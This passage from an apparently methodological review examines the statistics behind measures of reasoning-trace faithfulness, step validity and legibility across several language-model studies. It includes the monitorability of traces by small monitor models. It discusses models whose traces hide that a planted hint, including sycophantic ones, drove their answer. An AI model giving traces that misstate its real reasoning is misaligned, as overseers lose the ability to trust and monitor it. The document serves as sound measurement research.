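The closest these studies come to a repeat measurement of step validity uses a broader rubric. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini mark traces from 1 to 5 on four qualities: whether the steps follow logically, whether each step helps and calculates correctly, whether the trace stays with the facts of the problem, and "faithfulness", meaning internal consistency. The reasoning score is the average of the four marks, so it mixes step validity with other qualities, and a mark of 3 does not identify a faulty step.

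Ten people marked 500 samples without seeing the marks from the judge model, GPT-4o-mini. Their marks were within one point of the judge's in 78% of cases, with a Spearman correlation of 0.73. GPT-4o's marks were within one point of GPT-4o-mini's in 82% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's were in 75% of cases.

The percentages are a poor measure of reliability. On a five-point scale, a mark of 4 is within one point of three of the five possible marks. Suppose two judges assign marks at random, each giving 60% fives, 25% fours, 10% threes, 3% twos and 2% ones. They will be within one point of each other 79% of the time, but their marks will have a correlation of zero. Two judges' marks can also correlate perfectly without ever being within one point, for example if one judge uses only 3, 4 and 5 and the other always gives exactly two points less.

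The correlation of 0.73 is more useful, because random marking cannot produce it. But it reflects errors in the people's marks as well as the judge's, so it isn't the judge's reliability. If the judge and the people measure the same thing with independent errors and are equally reliable, each has a reliability of 0.73. If the people's reliability is instead 0.60, the judge's is 0.89. If they might measure different things, the attenuation formula gives only a minimum for each reliability. The correlation cannot exceed the square root of either one, so each must be at least 0.73², or 0.53. These figures would probably be lower for a single model's attempts at one question, where traces differ less.

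Pathak and colleagues also gave the judge the correct answer along with the trace. This probably makes its scores more consistent, because a wrong final answer is easy to notice. But the scores may then be consistent partly because they reflect whether the final answer is correct, which would itself produce part of any correlation between the reasoning score and accuracy.

They also tested reproducibility across models. Nine models answered the questions in six benchmarks under four conditions: a direct prompt, a prompt with examples, and a request for step-by-step reasoning at two settings of randomness. Within each benchmark, they ranked the models separately under each condition and correlated the rankings. The average correlation was 0.72 for the reasoning score and 0.49 for accuracy. From one condition to another, 19.9% of model pairs swapped order on the reasoning score and 29.9% on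 accuracy.

If the conditions are interchangeable, 0.72 and 0.49 estimate the reliability of a ranking from one condition. This assumption is doubtful because some models may really gain more than others from reasoning step by step, and the calculation treats that difference as noise. If GPT-4o-mini consistently scored one model's layout higher, that would raise the figures.

Pathak and colleagues also favour the reasoning score because it stabilises with fewer questions. With 25 questions, a model's accuracy had a typical standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, compared with less than 4 for the reasoning score. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because reliability depends on how large the differences between models are relative to the noise. Pass/fail results are inherently noisy. At a true accuracy of 70%, an average over 25 questions has a standard deviation of 9.2 points.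 Marks that mostly fall in the upper half of a scale vary less, but the differences between models may shrink as well.

### Three classifiers for the same faithfulness test

In the hint test for faithfulness, someone has to decide whether a trace acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, examined how much depends on that decision. Twelve open models, from 7 billion to a trillion parameters, answered 498 questions with five types of hint, each pointing to a wrong option. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted option and classified all of them in three ways:

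- a list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", that count as an acknowledgement wherever they occur;
- a pipeline that applies the same patterns, then sends traces without a match to three judge models for a majority vote;
- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer and not just something the trace mentions in passing.

The patterns classed 74.4% of the traces as faithful, the pipeline 82.6% and Sonnet 69.7%. To compare the pipeline with Sonnet case by case, Young used Cohen's kappa, which corrects an agreement rate for chance:

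κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement rate, and p<sub>e</sub> is the rate expected if the two classifiers kept their overall shares of "faithful" verdicts but distributed them independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance. Kappa over all the traces was 0.28. The last column of the table, calculated from Young's counts, gives the highest kappa possible with the two classifiers' shares of faithful verdicts.

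| Hint type | Traces | Faithful: pipeline | Faithful: Sonnet | Faithful only in pipeline | Faithful only for Sonnet | κ | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97% | 54% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 69% | 36% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60% | 70% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88% | 79% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
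| Grader | 2,829 | 81% | 78% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 | 0.91 |

Sycophancy hints, such as a professor's opinion, have the lowest kappa (0.06), but their verdicts are not the noisiest. Sonnet accepted only two traces that the pipeline rejected, so the two classifiers differ almost entirely in how strict they are. The pipeline accepts a trace that mentions the professor, while Sonnet also requires the professor's opinion to have mattered. Either classifier might give nearly identical verdicts if Young ran it again. Because kappa here measures agreement between two definitions, using it as a reliability in the attenuation formula would be a mistake.

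Young concludes that the disagreements are systematic rather than random. The counts support this for sycophancy, but much less for grader hints. On grader hints, the two classifiers have nearly the same overall rate, yet they disagree in both directions, on a total of 543 traces (19%). A difference in strictness could account for only a small part of that. The rest may be random error, or the classifiers may respond to different features of the text. Running each classifier twice would help distinguish these explanations.

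The choice of classifier also changes which models look faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve under the pipeline (98.9%) and seventh under Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B went from ninth to third. The two rankings correlate at 0.67, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.90. The rankings from the pattern list and the pipeline correlate at 0.99, but the pipeline includes the pattern list, so they share most of their classifications and mistakes.

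Comparisons between papers are even riskier. For DeepSeek-R1, the pipeline gave 94.8% and Sonnet gave 74.8%, but an earlier study by other researchers reported 39%. That study used different prompts and a different version of the model, so the classifier may not explain the whole gap.

### Legibility with new readers and new subjects

Roytburg and colleagues measured a trace's legibility by how much its opening part helps a smaller model, the reader, and tested this measure by changing the reader. Rankings of the twelve models that wrote the traces had an average correlation of 0.90 between the two main readers, Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B. Rankings from a somewhat stronger reader, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, correlated with theirs at 0.80 to 0.96. On a smaller set of problems, several other readers' agreement with Phi-3-Mini ranged from 0.74 to 0.93.

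This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on one small model's quirks. It doesn't show that the ranking would hold for a new set of traces, because all the readers saw the same ones. If a model happened to write an unusually helpful trace for some problem, every reader benefited, and that luck counted as agreement between them. The figure applies to averages over many problems, so it also doesn't show whether two readers would agree about which of one model's traces are easier to use.

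Changing the subject changes both the traces and the problems. Roytburg and colleagues used competition mathematics (MATH), science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles from law school admissions tests (LSAT). Rankings of models by the usefulness of their traces had an average correlation of 0.81 between subjects. For accuracy, they report a correlation of 0.52 between science and mathematics, so usefulness was more consistent across subjects than accuracy.

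Some of this stability may come from how much each model tends to write. Rankings by number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) correlated at 0.86 between subjects, and longer traces tended to be more useful. After Roytburg and colleagues adjusted usefulness for length, the new ranking still correlated at 0.73 with the original, so length doesn't explain the whole ranking.

### Which figures can produce a ceiling

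The main figures fall into several kinds, and few of them share both a unit and a source of variation.

| Score | What changed | Units | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | wording, option order, examples | questions, one model | at most 0.65 (reliability) | Li and Ni |
| Accuracy | sample of 32 attempts | problems labelled hard | 0.80 (overlap) | Chakma and colleagues |
| Accuracy | late checkpoint | models | 1.2 to 27.9 (signal-to-noise ratio) | Heineman and colleagues |
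| Gain in accuracy | training run | problems, one base model | 0.28 and 0.36 (shared part of one run's variance) | Duan |
| Accuracy | prompt condition | 9 models | 0.49 (rank correlation) | Pathak and colleagues |
| Reasoning score | prompt condition | the same 9 models | 0.72 (rank correlation) | Pathak and colleagues |
| Reasoning score | judge or person | traces | 0.73 (rank correlation) | Pathak and colleagues |
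| Faithfulness | classifier | traces | 0.06 to 0.42 (kappa) | Young |
| Faithfulness | classifier | 12 models | 0.67 (rank correlation) | Young |
| Usefulness to a small reader | reader | a partly different set of 12 models | 0.90 (rank correlation) | Roytburg and colleagues |
| Usefulness to a small reader | subject | the same 12 models | 0.81 (rank correlation) | Roytburg and colleagues |
| Accuracy | subject | the same 12 models | 0.52 (rank correlation) | Roytburg and colleagues |

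Multiplying the 0.65 in the first row by the 0.73 from the judge comparison would be meaningless, because 0.65 applies to questions and 0.73 applies to traces. Two other combinations are meaningful.

For Pathak and colleagues' nine models, the ceiling on the correlation between accuracy and the reasoning score is √(0.49 × 0.72), or 0.59, under one prompt condition. With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, so the study would probably fail to detect even a perfect underlying correlation. Averaging each score over four prompt conditions would raise the ceiling to about 0.85. These calculations assume that the errors in the two scores are independent, but a prompt that a model misinterprets can lower both scores at once and push the observed correlation above the ceiling.

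The other combination is accuracy and usefulness for the twelve models in Roytburg and colleagues' study. Usefulness scores correlate at 0.88 between LSAT and MATH and at 0.78 between GPQA and LSAT. The three pairs average 0.81, so the correlation between GPQA and MATH must be about 0.77. Accuracy scores correlate at 0.52 for that same pair, so the ceiling for scores from a single subject is √(0.52 × 0.77), or 0.63. This calculation counts a model's real strengths in one subject as noise, which is right for a claim about models in general but makes the ceiling too low for a claim about mathematics alone.

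There is no comparable ceiling for faithfulness. Young collected the traces with randomness switched off and a fixed seed, so the data cannot show whether a model that acknowledged a hint once would do so again. For step validity, the three checks by Pathak and colleagues compared the judge with other judges and with people, not with itself, and they concern a whole rubric. Zheng and colleagues collected expert labels for single steps, but they dropped solutions on which too few annotators agreed, which makes the remaining labels look more reproducible than a new annotator's would be. For legibility, all the repeat readers were models, so the figures may not apply to people.

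The largest gap is that none of these studies measured the reliability of step validity or faithfulness scores across single traces. We would need both reliabilities to calculate a ceiling for the invented correlation of 0.25 between the two scores, which came from a thousand traces.

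## Observation: correlations reported across and within models

A published correlation usually comes with an interval or a mark of significance, and both depend on what the researchers treated as the source of random variation. Roytburg and colleagues published every model's accuracy and legibility on every dataset, so readers can easily check this dependence by recalculating the correlation between the two measures in other ways.

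### How much a trace helps a smaller model

The legibility score in that study is called transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues collected about 84,000 traces from twelve open models on MATH, GPQA and LSAT. They scored each trace that ended in a correct answer as follows:

1. Split the trace into sentences and cut it after every third one.
2. Give each opening portion to a small model, which continues the reasoning for up to 1,024 tokens and answers.
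3. Mark each answer right or wrong, and group the marks by how much of the trace the small model had seen, in steps of 2%.
4. Average over the steps.

A trace scores about 0.4 if the small model fails until it is given 60% of the trace and succeeds from then on. A model's usefulness is the average score of its traces across two small models. On MATH, usefulness ranged from 0.34 for Magistral-Small to 0.60 for Kimi-K2-Thinking.

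A reader can also succeed by copying the answer from the trace. In traces that state the right answer, it typically first appears 87% to 89% of the way through. Roytburg and colleagues therefore recalculated the score using only portions that did not yet contain the answer. Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA, so copying explains part of its score. Copying does not explain the ranking as a whole, because the new ranking of all model–dataset pairs still correlated at 0.81 with the original.

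### What the interval around −0.39 covers

The correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and usefulness comes from 36 points, one for each combination of model and dataset. The published 95% interval is narrow, from −0.42 to −0.36. Roytburg and colleagues computed it by resampling the traces 1,000 times within each combination of dataset, model and small reader, so every resample contained the same twelve models and three datasets. The interval therefore shows only how much the coefficient would change with other traces from these models, not with other models.

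They did allow for the choice of models when they correlated usefulness with a second score, which measures how evenly a trace's help is spread over its length. That correlation is −0.51. They left out models in turn to get its interval, which runs from −0.65 to −0.33 and is about five times as wide.

The table gives rough intervals from Fisher's transformation for other choices of unit. The coefficients in the last four rows are recalculated from the published scores.

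| Units | ρ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Traces resampled, models and datasets fixed | −0.39 | −0.42 to −0.36 |
| 36 model–dataset points, treated as independent | −0.39 | −0.64 to −0.07 |
| 12 models, if their correlation were also −0.39 | −0.39 | −0.79 to 0.24 |
| 12 models, overall accuracy and usefulness rank | −0.17 | −0.68 to 0.45 |
| 12 models, MATH only | −0.25 | −0.72 to 0.38 |
| 12 models, GPQA only | −0.13 | −0.66 to 0.48 |
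| 12 models, LSAT only | −0.06 | −0.61 to 0.53 |

The coefficient of −0.39 comes from pooling the datasets, and no comparison of the twelve models gives a value near it. On average, the models' traces were less useful on the datasets where accuracy was higher: accuracy and usefulness averaged 83% and 0.45 on MATH, 57% and 0.48 on LSAT, and 50% and 0.55 on GPQA. About four-fifths of the covariance of the 36 pairs of ranks is between the datasets. After subtracting each dataset's average rank, the correlation is −0.13.

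For someone choosing a model, the relevant correlation is therefore closer to −0.17 than to −0.39. At −0.17, the more accurate of two models would write the more useful traces about 45% of the time, compared with 37% at −0.39.

### Whether accurate models write less useful traces

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that current training methods produce traces that work for strong models but are "pedagogically opaque". GPT-OSS-120B fits this description, with the highest accuracy and the second-lowest usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness. The correlation between accuracy and usefulness is negative across all twelve models but rises to 0.27 without the two GPT-OSS models.

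Noise doesn't seem to explain why the correlation is weak. The agreement between subjects suggests that noise limits the correlation between averages over all three to roughly 0.82, so correcting −0.17 for it would only give about −0.2. But with twelve models, the true value could be much higher or lower.

Range is a problem on MATH, where eleven of the models scored between 79% and 96% and QwQ-32B scored 40%. Dropping QwQ-32B weakens the MATH correlation from −0.25 to −0.17. The limit of 8,192 tokens per response, including the answer, may also matter. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 6,816 tokens on GPQA and got 29% right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If verbose models sometimes reached the limit before finishing, it lowered their accuracy. Longer traces also tended to be more useful, so the limit could have produced a negative correlation by itself. Adjusting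 for length changed the pooled coefficient only from −0.39 to −0.37, but that adjustment used all 36 points together and did not remove the differences between datasets.

Problem selection could push in the same direction. According to the paper's main text, the usefulness score covers only problems that all the models solved, but the appendix describes using every problem that the scored model solved. The appendix's counts of correct traces match its description. If that description is right, a weak model's score comes mostly from easy problems, where a small reader needs less help, while a strong model's score includes harder ones. This would make the weak model look more legible than it is.

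Roytburg and colleagues also measured the usefulness of traces that ended in wrong answers. Within each dataset, the resulting ranking of models correlated at 0.64 to 0.81 with the ranking from correct traces. The ranking is therefore not specific to correct traces, but it is still biased by difficulty. A weak model fails on some easy problems that a strong model solves, so its wrong traces, like its correct ones, tend to come from easier problems. Comparing all the models on the same problems would remove this bias.

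### Reward models at three levels

The same study compared usefulness with the scores of reward models, which developers use to rate outputs during training. Across single traces, the correlations were near zero, between −0.09 and 0.02. Across the 36 model–dataset averages, the scores of two general reward models correlated with usefulness at −0.26 and −0.30. These correlations shrank to −0.08 and −0.09 when Roytburg and colleagues averaged the reward scores only over the 1,761 problems that all twelve models had solved.

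Their explanation, that accuracy produced the −0.3, is plausible. A model's average reward over all its traces includes the wrong ones, so if reward models give wrong answers lower scores, the average partly measures accuracy. Its correlation with usefulness would then partly reflect any link between accuracy and usefulness, including the one created by the datasets. This explanation fits a process reward model less well, because such a model should also give faulty solutions lower scores, but its correlation with usefulness was 0.02 over all traces.

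Besides changing accuracy, restricting the data to commonly solved problems leaves only the easy ones, because even the weakest model on each dataset had to solve them. Reward scores may vary little among these problems, and a narrow range would shrink the correlation even if reward models did respond to legibility. Comparing the spread of reward scores before and after the restriction would show how much of the drop in correlation the narrower range explains.

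Noise could also explain the near-zero result for single traces, because Roytburg and colleagues don't report how reliable a single trace's usefulness score is. The traces also come from different models and datasets, so relations in opposite directions may have cancelled out. These figures don't contradict their claim that reward models otherwise ignore legibility, but the correlation of −0.3 is itself barely distinguishable from zero. With 36 independent points, a correlation of −0.28 has an interval of −0.56 to 0.05.

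### A strong correlation and an uninformative null

In the study by Roytburg and colleagues, eleven models were enough to establish one relation. The researchers asked small models to act as monitors, which read a problem and a trace and judge whether the reasoning is fully correct. Some of the faulty traces were natural failures. For the others, Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted an error into a correct trace and carried it through to the final answer.

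On MATH, they correlated each model's usefulness with the monitor's precision on its traces, meaning the share of flagged traces that really were faulty. With Phi-3-Mini as the monitor, the correlation was 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. With eleven models, the confidence interval for 0.90 is roughly 0.65 to 0.97, so the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance in which models were chosen. However, Phi-3-Mini was also one of the two readers used to compute the usefulness score, which could inflate the correlation. With OLMo-3-7B, which was not one of those readers, the correlations were 0.68 and 0.72. Adjusting for trace length lowered the Phi-3-Mini correlation from 0.90 to 0.84 for planted errors, but from 0.87 to 0.48 for natural ones.

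On GPQA, no correlation between usefulness and the monitors' performance remained after adjusting for length. Roytburg and colleagues attribute this to the small models' lack of scientific knowledge. Phi-3-Mini's balanced accuracy, which averages its success rates on faulty and sound traces, was 0.57 for planted errors and 0.54 for natural ones, where guessing gives 0.50. The scores of a monitor that is nearly guessing are mostly noise, so they cannot correlate strongly with legibility or any other measure. The result is therefore little evidence about whether legible science traces would help a more knowledgeable monitor.

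### Comparing attempts at the same question

Comparing each model only with itself avoids many of these problems. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) collected 16 traces per question from each of ten models. The questions were 300 competition mathematics problems from the HARP collection and the 198 science questions in GPQA's Diamond subset. This gave 4,800 mathematics traces and about 3,200 science traces per model.

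They measured three features of each trace:

- its length in characters;
- its review ratio, the share of the text that checks, restates or undoes earlier work instead of advancing it, as labelled by the model Llama 4 Maverick;
- its failed-step fraction, the share of steps that belong to abandoned lines of attack.

For the last of these features, Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned each trace into a diagram of steps and coloured the abandoned ones. An abandoned step may be valid, and a trace with no abandoned steps can still reach a wrong answer. None of the features measures step validity, faithfulness or legibility, so the study is mainly useful here for its method.

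To remove the effect of question difficulty, Feng and colleagues subtracted each question's average from the feature and from correctness, and dropped questions that a model always or never solved. They computed the correlations separately for each model and looked for patterns that recurred across models.

For most models, shorter traces for the same question were more often correct on both datasets. Most models also did better with less reviewing, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better with more reviewing in mathematics. A lower failed-step fraction was correlated with higher accuracy in all ten models, in both mathematics and science.

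Feng and colleagues present the coefficients as shades of colour with stars for significance, without printed values or intervals. The stars are a poor guide to strength because, with 4,800 traces, a correlation of only 0.03 would be significant at the 5% level. Even with 1,000 traces left after filtering, 0.06 would be enough. There is good evidence that the relation exists in each of these models, but it could be too weak to help much in judging a single trace. A second analysis, a logistic regression with a separate baseline for each question, gave the same signs wherever the first found a significant correlation.

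The design rules out question difficulty, subject, model size and training recipe as causes of the correlations, but not temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Feng and colleagues sampled at four temperatures, and the higher ones may have made some traces both messier and less accurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet allowed only one temperature, and its failed-step fraction still correlated with accuracy, so temperature cannot fully explain the correlation for that feature. But Claude was also the exception to the pattern for reviewing in mathematics. Subtracting the average for each question and temperature would show whether temperature contributes to the correlations.

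Correlations in mathematics were stronger on harder questions. Feng and colleagues suggest that easy questions can be solved in many ways, so the features of a trace matter less. Restricted range is another explanation. When a model solves a question 15 times out of 16, the variance in correctness is about a quarter of what it is when the model solves a question half the time.

### From correlations to choosing and editing traces

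Feng and colleagues also used the features to choose answers. They sampled 64 traces per problem and kept the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, this improved accuracy by roughly 5 to 13% over a random choice. They describe the test as causal evidence, but selecting a trace doesn't change it, so a feature that correlates with good reasoning without causing it would also be a good selector.

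On another set of HARP problems, choosing the shortest trace reduced the Qwen models' accuracy to zero, even though shorter traces tend to be better. Feng and colleagues suspect that Qwen had seen the problems in training. Whatever the cause, a correlation describes the trend over all traces, and the shortest of 64 can be very unusual.

Editing traces is a more direct test. Feng and colleagues took traces with wrong answers and had the model continue either from just after the first abandoned branch or from just before it. Removing the branch raised the success rate from 21% to 29% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 28% to 36% for GPT-OSS-120B. They conclude that failed attempts bias the reasoning that follows. However, they edited only traces that had gone wrong, so cutting any stretch of text might have helped by letting the model start again from an earlier point. Removing a successful stretch of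 the same length would test this.

### Why Feng and colleagues do not pool models

When Feng and colleagues compared the ten models' averages, they found no consistent relation between accuracy and either length or reviewing. The failed-step fraction showed some relation to accuracy, mostly on GPQA-Diamond. They attribute the lack of a pattern to differences in style. One model may routinely recheck its work, which makes its traces longer without making it less accurate. Pooling its traces with those of a terser model would make it hard to tell whether a particular long trace had gone wrong or only reflected the model's style.

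With ten models, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so a null result is weak evidence. The argument about style is more convincing because it would apply with any number of models. It also applies to the correlation between usefulness and trace length in the legibility study, which may partly reflect how companies train their models to write. That correlation may not hold among traces by the same model.

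### Disguised accuracy

A strong correlation across models can also come from how a score is constructed. To study how faithfulness changes with model size, Lanham and colleagues (2023) replaced their trace-editing tests with a test that takes less compute. They asked each question with and without a reasoning trace and counted an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness. By this measure, unfaithfulness fell as models grew to 13 billion parameters and then rose.

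Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the study with 15 open models from three families on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. One family showed a similar V shape, but its smallest models tended to choose the same letter whatever the options said, so their answers matched with and without a trace.

To allow for this habit, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options and counted how often a model chose the same letter as before, with no trace either time. They then divided:

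normalised unfaithfulness = (share of answers unchanged by the trace) / (share of letters unchanged by shuffling)

The original score had almost no linear relation to accuracy across combinations of model and benchmark, with an R² of 0.025 (R² is the square of the correlation). The normalised score had an R² of 0.74, a correlation of about 0.86, with more accurate models looking less faithful. Bentham and colleagues give no confidence interval, but even if the 15 models are the only independent points, the interval is roughly 0.62 to 0.95, so the small sample probably doesn't explain the correlation.

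An invented model shows how the formula can produce this result. Suppose every question has four options. The model knows the answer to a share a of the questions, with or without a trace, and guesses afresh on the rest. Its answers with and without a trace agree on all the questions it knows and on a quarter of the others, so the numerator is a + (1 − a)/4. That is also its accuracy. Shuffling moves the right option to a random place, so the letter stays the same a quarter of the time. Then

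normalised unfaithfulness = accuracy / (1/4) = 4 × accuracy

The score is accuracy multiplied by four. It doesn't depend on what the traces contain, so it would be the same even if every trace described the model's reasoning perfectly.

If the model instead defaults to one letter when it doesn't know the answer, its answer never changes and the original score is 100% whatever its accuracy. The normalised score still rises with knowledge, from 1 to 4. This helps to explain why the original score hardly correlated with accuracy. Weak models kept their answers because they defaulted to the same letter, and strong models because they were right both times. This produces a V-shaped relation, which can have a linear correlation near zero. The weak correlation therefore did not show that the original score measured something separate from accuracy.

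Real models differ from the invented one because traces sometimes correct or spoil an answer. But accuracy still limits the score, since a model that is right 90% of the time with a trace and 90% without must give the same answer on at least 80% of the questions. Random sampling adds another error. Bentham and colleagues sampled the traces at a temperature of 0.8, and two traces for one question can lead to different answers, so some answers that appeared to depend on the trace may have changed by chance.

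None of this proves that strong models are as faithful as weak ones. Bentham and colleagues suggest that capable models may have learned the facts in a trace well enough to answer without writing it. Such a model might use its traces less, or it might go through the same steps internally. Bentham and colleagues argue that higher accuracy isn't automatically evidence of less faithful traces, and they caution against using the rate of changed answers to measure faithfulness.

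Another proposed test is to find where a model stores the knowledge behind a step, alter it, and check whether the answer changes more than it does after a random alteration. By 2026, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* listed erasing such knowledge among the main families of faithfulness test. These tests do not treat an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness merely because the model was right both times.

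### Correlations across checkpoints

All three studies measured finished models. Following one model through training would show whether, for example, its traces become less legible as its accuracy rises. Heineman and colleagues compared checkpoints, but only on accuracy and related scores. Feng and colleagues leave the effect of training on their trace features to future work.

No published study seems to have correlated two of the four scores across the checkpoints of a run and reported the reliability of both. The studies of finished models don't report the reliabilities needed either. Roytburg and colleagues report how stable their rankings are across readers and subjects, but not across repeated traces. Feng and colleagues checked their review labels against human labels on 30 traces and found about 90% agreement, but they don't report how well a second diagram of the same trace would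 reproduce its failed-step fraction. Bentham and colleagues give no reliability for their unfaithfulness scores. So even if someone reported a weak correlation between changes from one checkpoint to the next, it would be hard to interpret.

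## Several methods for the same property

A reliable score can still produce a misleading correlation. If one judge model grades each trace's faithfulness and legibility, its preference for tidy formatting can raise both scores and make them correlate. If researchers use the judge to grade legibility but test faithfulness by editing the trace, that preference affects only the legibility score and weakens the correlation. Researchers who use only one method for each property can't separate these effects from a real relation between the properties.

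In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring every property by every method and collecting the correlations in one table, the multitrait–multimethod table ("trait" was their word for a property). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, draw three checks from it:

- Scores for the same property should correlate strongly, whatever the methods.
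- They should correlate more strongly than scores for different properties do.
- Scores for different properties should not correlate unusually strongly just because they share a method.

### A table with two properties and two methods

Suppose a judge model marks a thousand traces for faithfulness and for legibility. A behavioural test of faithfulness deletes part of each trace and records how far the probability of the answer falls. A behavioural test of legibility records how often a small model reaches the right answer from the opening of the trace. In this invented table, the figures in brackets are reliabilities:

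| | Faithfulness, judge | Legibility, judge | Faithfulness, test | Legibility, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, judge | (0.80) | | | |
| Legibility, judge | 0.56 | (0.80) | | |
| Faithfulness, test | 0.42 | 0.08 | (0.60) | |
| Legibility, test | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.12 | (0.60) |

For each property, the judge's scores and the test's scores correlate at 0.42. Noise limits this correlation to √(0.80 × 0.60), or 0.69, so the two methods agree moderately well. Different properties measured by different methods correlate at only 0.08, which suggests that the scores partly reflect the properties.

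The two tests correlate at 0.12, also well below 0.42. But the judge's two marks correlate at 0.56, so its faithfulness mark correlates more strongly with its legibility mark than with the faithfulness test. The judge's marks therefore contain a good deal of method variance, which comes from how a property is measured rather than from the property itself.

The figures follow from a simple recipe. The true correlation between the two constructs is 0.20. Each judge mark is 30% construct, 50% general impression of the trace and 20% random error, by share of variance. Each test score is 60% construct and 40% random error. Three studies of the same traces would then report very different results:

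| Methods used | Observed correlation | Corrected for attenuation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge for both properties | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Tests for both properties | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Judge for one, test for the other | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Correcting for attenuation gives the right value only when the scores contain no method variance, such as a general impression, because that variance counts as part of the stable score. A general impression inflates the correlation when both scores share it and shrinks the correlation when only one score has it.

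The full table allows a better estimate, which uses only correlations between different methods:

r<sub>true</sub> = √( (0.08 × 0.08) / (0.42 × 0.42) ) ≈ 0.2

The numerator contains the two correlations between different properties, and the denominator contains the two correlations between measures of the same property. Each of the four scores appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so its noise and method variance cancel out. This works only if the judge's general impression is unrelated to the test results. If long traces both impress the judge and help the small reader, the estimate will be wrong.

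### Three marks from one judge

In the study by Pathak and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini scored each trace for "faithfulness" (internal consistency), coherence, utility and factuality. The first three scores correlate with one another at 0.90 to 0.98, but factuality correlates with them at only 0.35 to 0.61. Pathak and colleagues conclude that the first three reflect one dominant logical quality, while factuality adds separate information.

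Another explanation is halo, the tendency of a rater's overall impression to influence the marks for particular qualities. Halo could easily arise here because the judge gives all four marks in response to a single prompt. The definitions also overlap, since unjustified logical leaps lower the mark for faithfulness and missing connecting logic lowers the mark for coherence. And because the judge receives the correct answer, a wrong final answer can lower several marks together.

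Halo can't fully explain the correlations, because the judge sometimes gives the same trace very different scores for different qualities. In some of its most confident traces, Phi-4-Reasoning solves the problem in a few lines and then repeats phrases such as "I'll produce answer" for thousands of characters. The judge gave two of the three published examples 5 out of 5 for factuality but only 1 or 2 for everything else. However, factuality's weaker correlations may also be due to a restricted range of scores, since Pathak and colleagues note that factual errors were rare on their mostly arithmetic benchmarks.

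The correlations are across 54 combinations of nine models and six benchmarks, not across single traces. Quality varies widely among these combinations. For the most confident traces, the average of the four marks, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, was 13 for Gemma-7B on common-sense questions and 99 for a DeepSeek model on simple arithmetic. Nearly any two good qualities will correlate across such a range. Correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 therefore don't show that coherence and utility are interchangeable when one model makes several attempts at the same question.

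The human marks correlated with the judge's at 0.73, but this figure pools all four qualities. The people also had the correct answer, so a shared overall impression could account for much of the correlation. A stronger check would be whether the judge's coherence mark agrees better with the human coherence mark than with the human utility mark. Pathak and colleagues collected the data for this comparison but report only the pooled figure.

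They did change the judge in another analysis. Their Filtered Reasoning Score is the average rubric mark on the 10% of traces in which a model was most confident, with confidence measured by the probabilities of its least likely words. They used this score to predict how much better a model's most confident trace would be than a random one. When GPT-4o-mini marked the traces for both the score and the outcome, the correlation across the 54 combinations was 0.49. When Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the outcome instead, the correlation fell to 0.37. Removing shared method variance would produce such a drop, but so would noisier marks from Haiku. The 95% interval for the 0.37 correlation, 0.13 to 0.56, includes 0.49.

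### A rubric and a reward model

Pathak and colleagues also compared the rubric with Math-Shepherd, a process reward model that scores individual steps. They report a correlation of 0.15 over all traces and 0.78 after filtering by confidence. A reader could easily conclude that the two scorers agree only on confident traces.

Both figures are rank correlations across nine models, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks. Both use rubric marks for only the most confident tenth of traces, and the filter changes only which traces the reward model's average covers. The 0.15 therefore compares the reward model's average over all traces with the rubric's average over that tenth. The two scorers could agree perfectly on every trace and still produce this result.

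The rubric ranks the models differently on random traces than on confident traces. In the published scores, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.60 on these four benchmarks, and Pathak and colleagues report 0.45 on all six. This moderate agreement supports their conclusion that filtering, not the choice of scorer, explains most of the difference.

They identify one effect of the scorer. The reward model ranked Phi-4-Reasoning first over all traces, which they attribute to the reward model accepting each repeated step as valid. But the rubric also ranks Phi-4-Reasoning first on these benchmarks when applied to random traces. They say the filtered rubric ranks the model eighth in mathematics, but their table of scores puts it fourth, so the 0.15 may need checking.

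Neither correlation is precise with nine models. The 95% intervals are roughly −0.57 to 0.74 for the correlation of 0.15 and 0.24 to 0.95 for the correlation of 0.78. To find out whether the scorers agree, a researcher would have to run both on the same traces and correlate their scores trace by trace.

### Shared formats across 56 benchmarks

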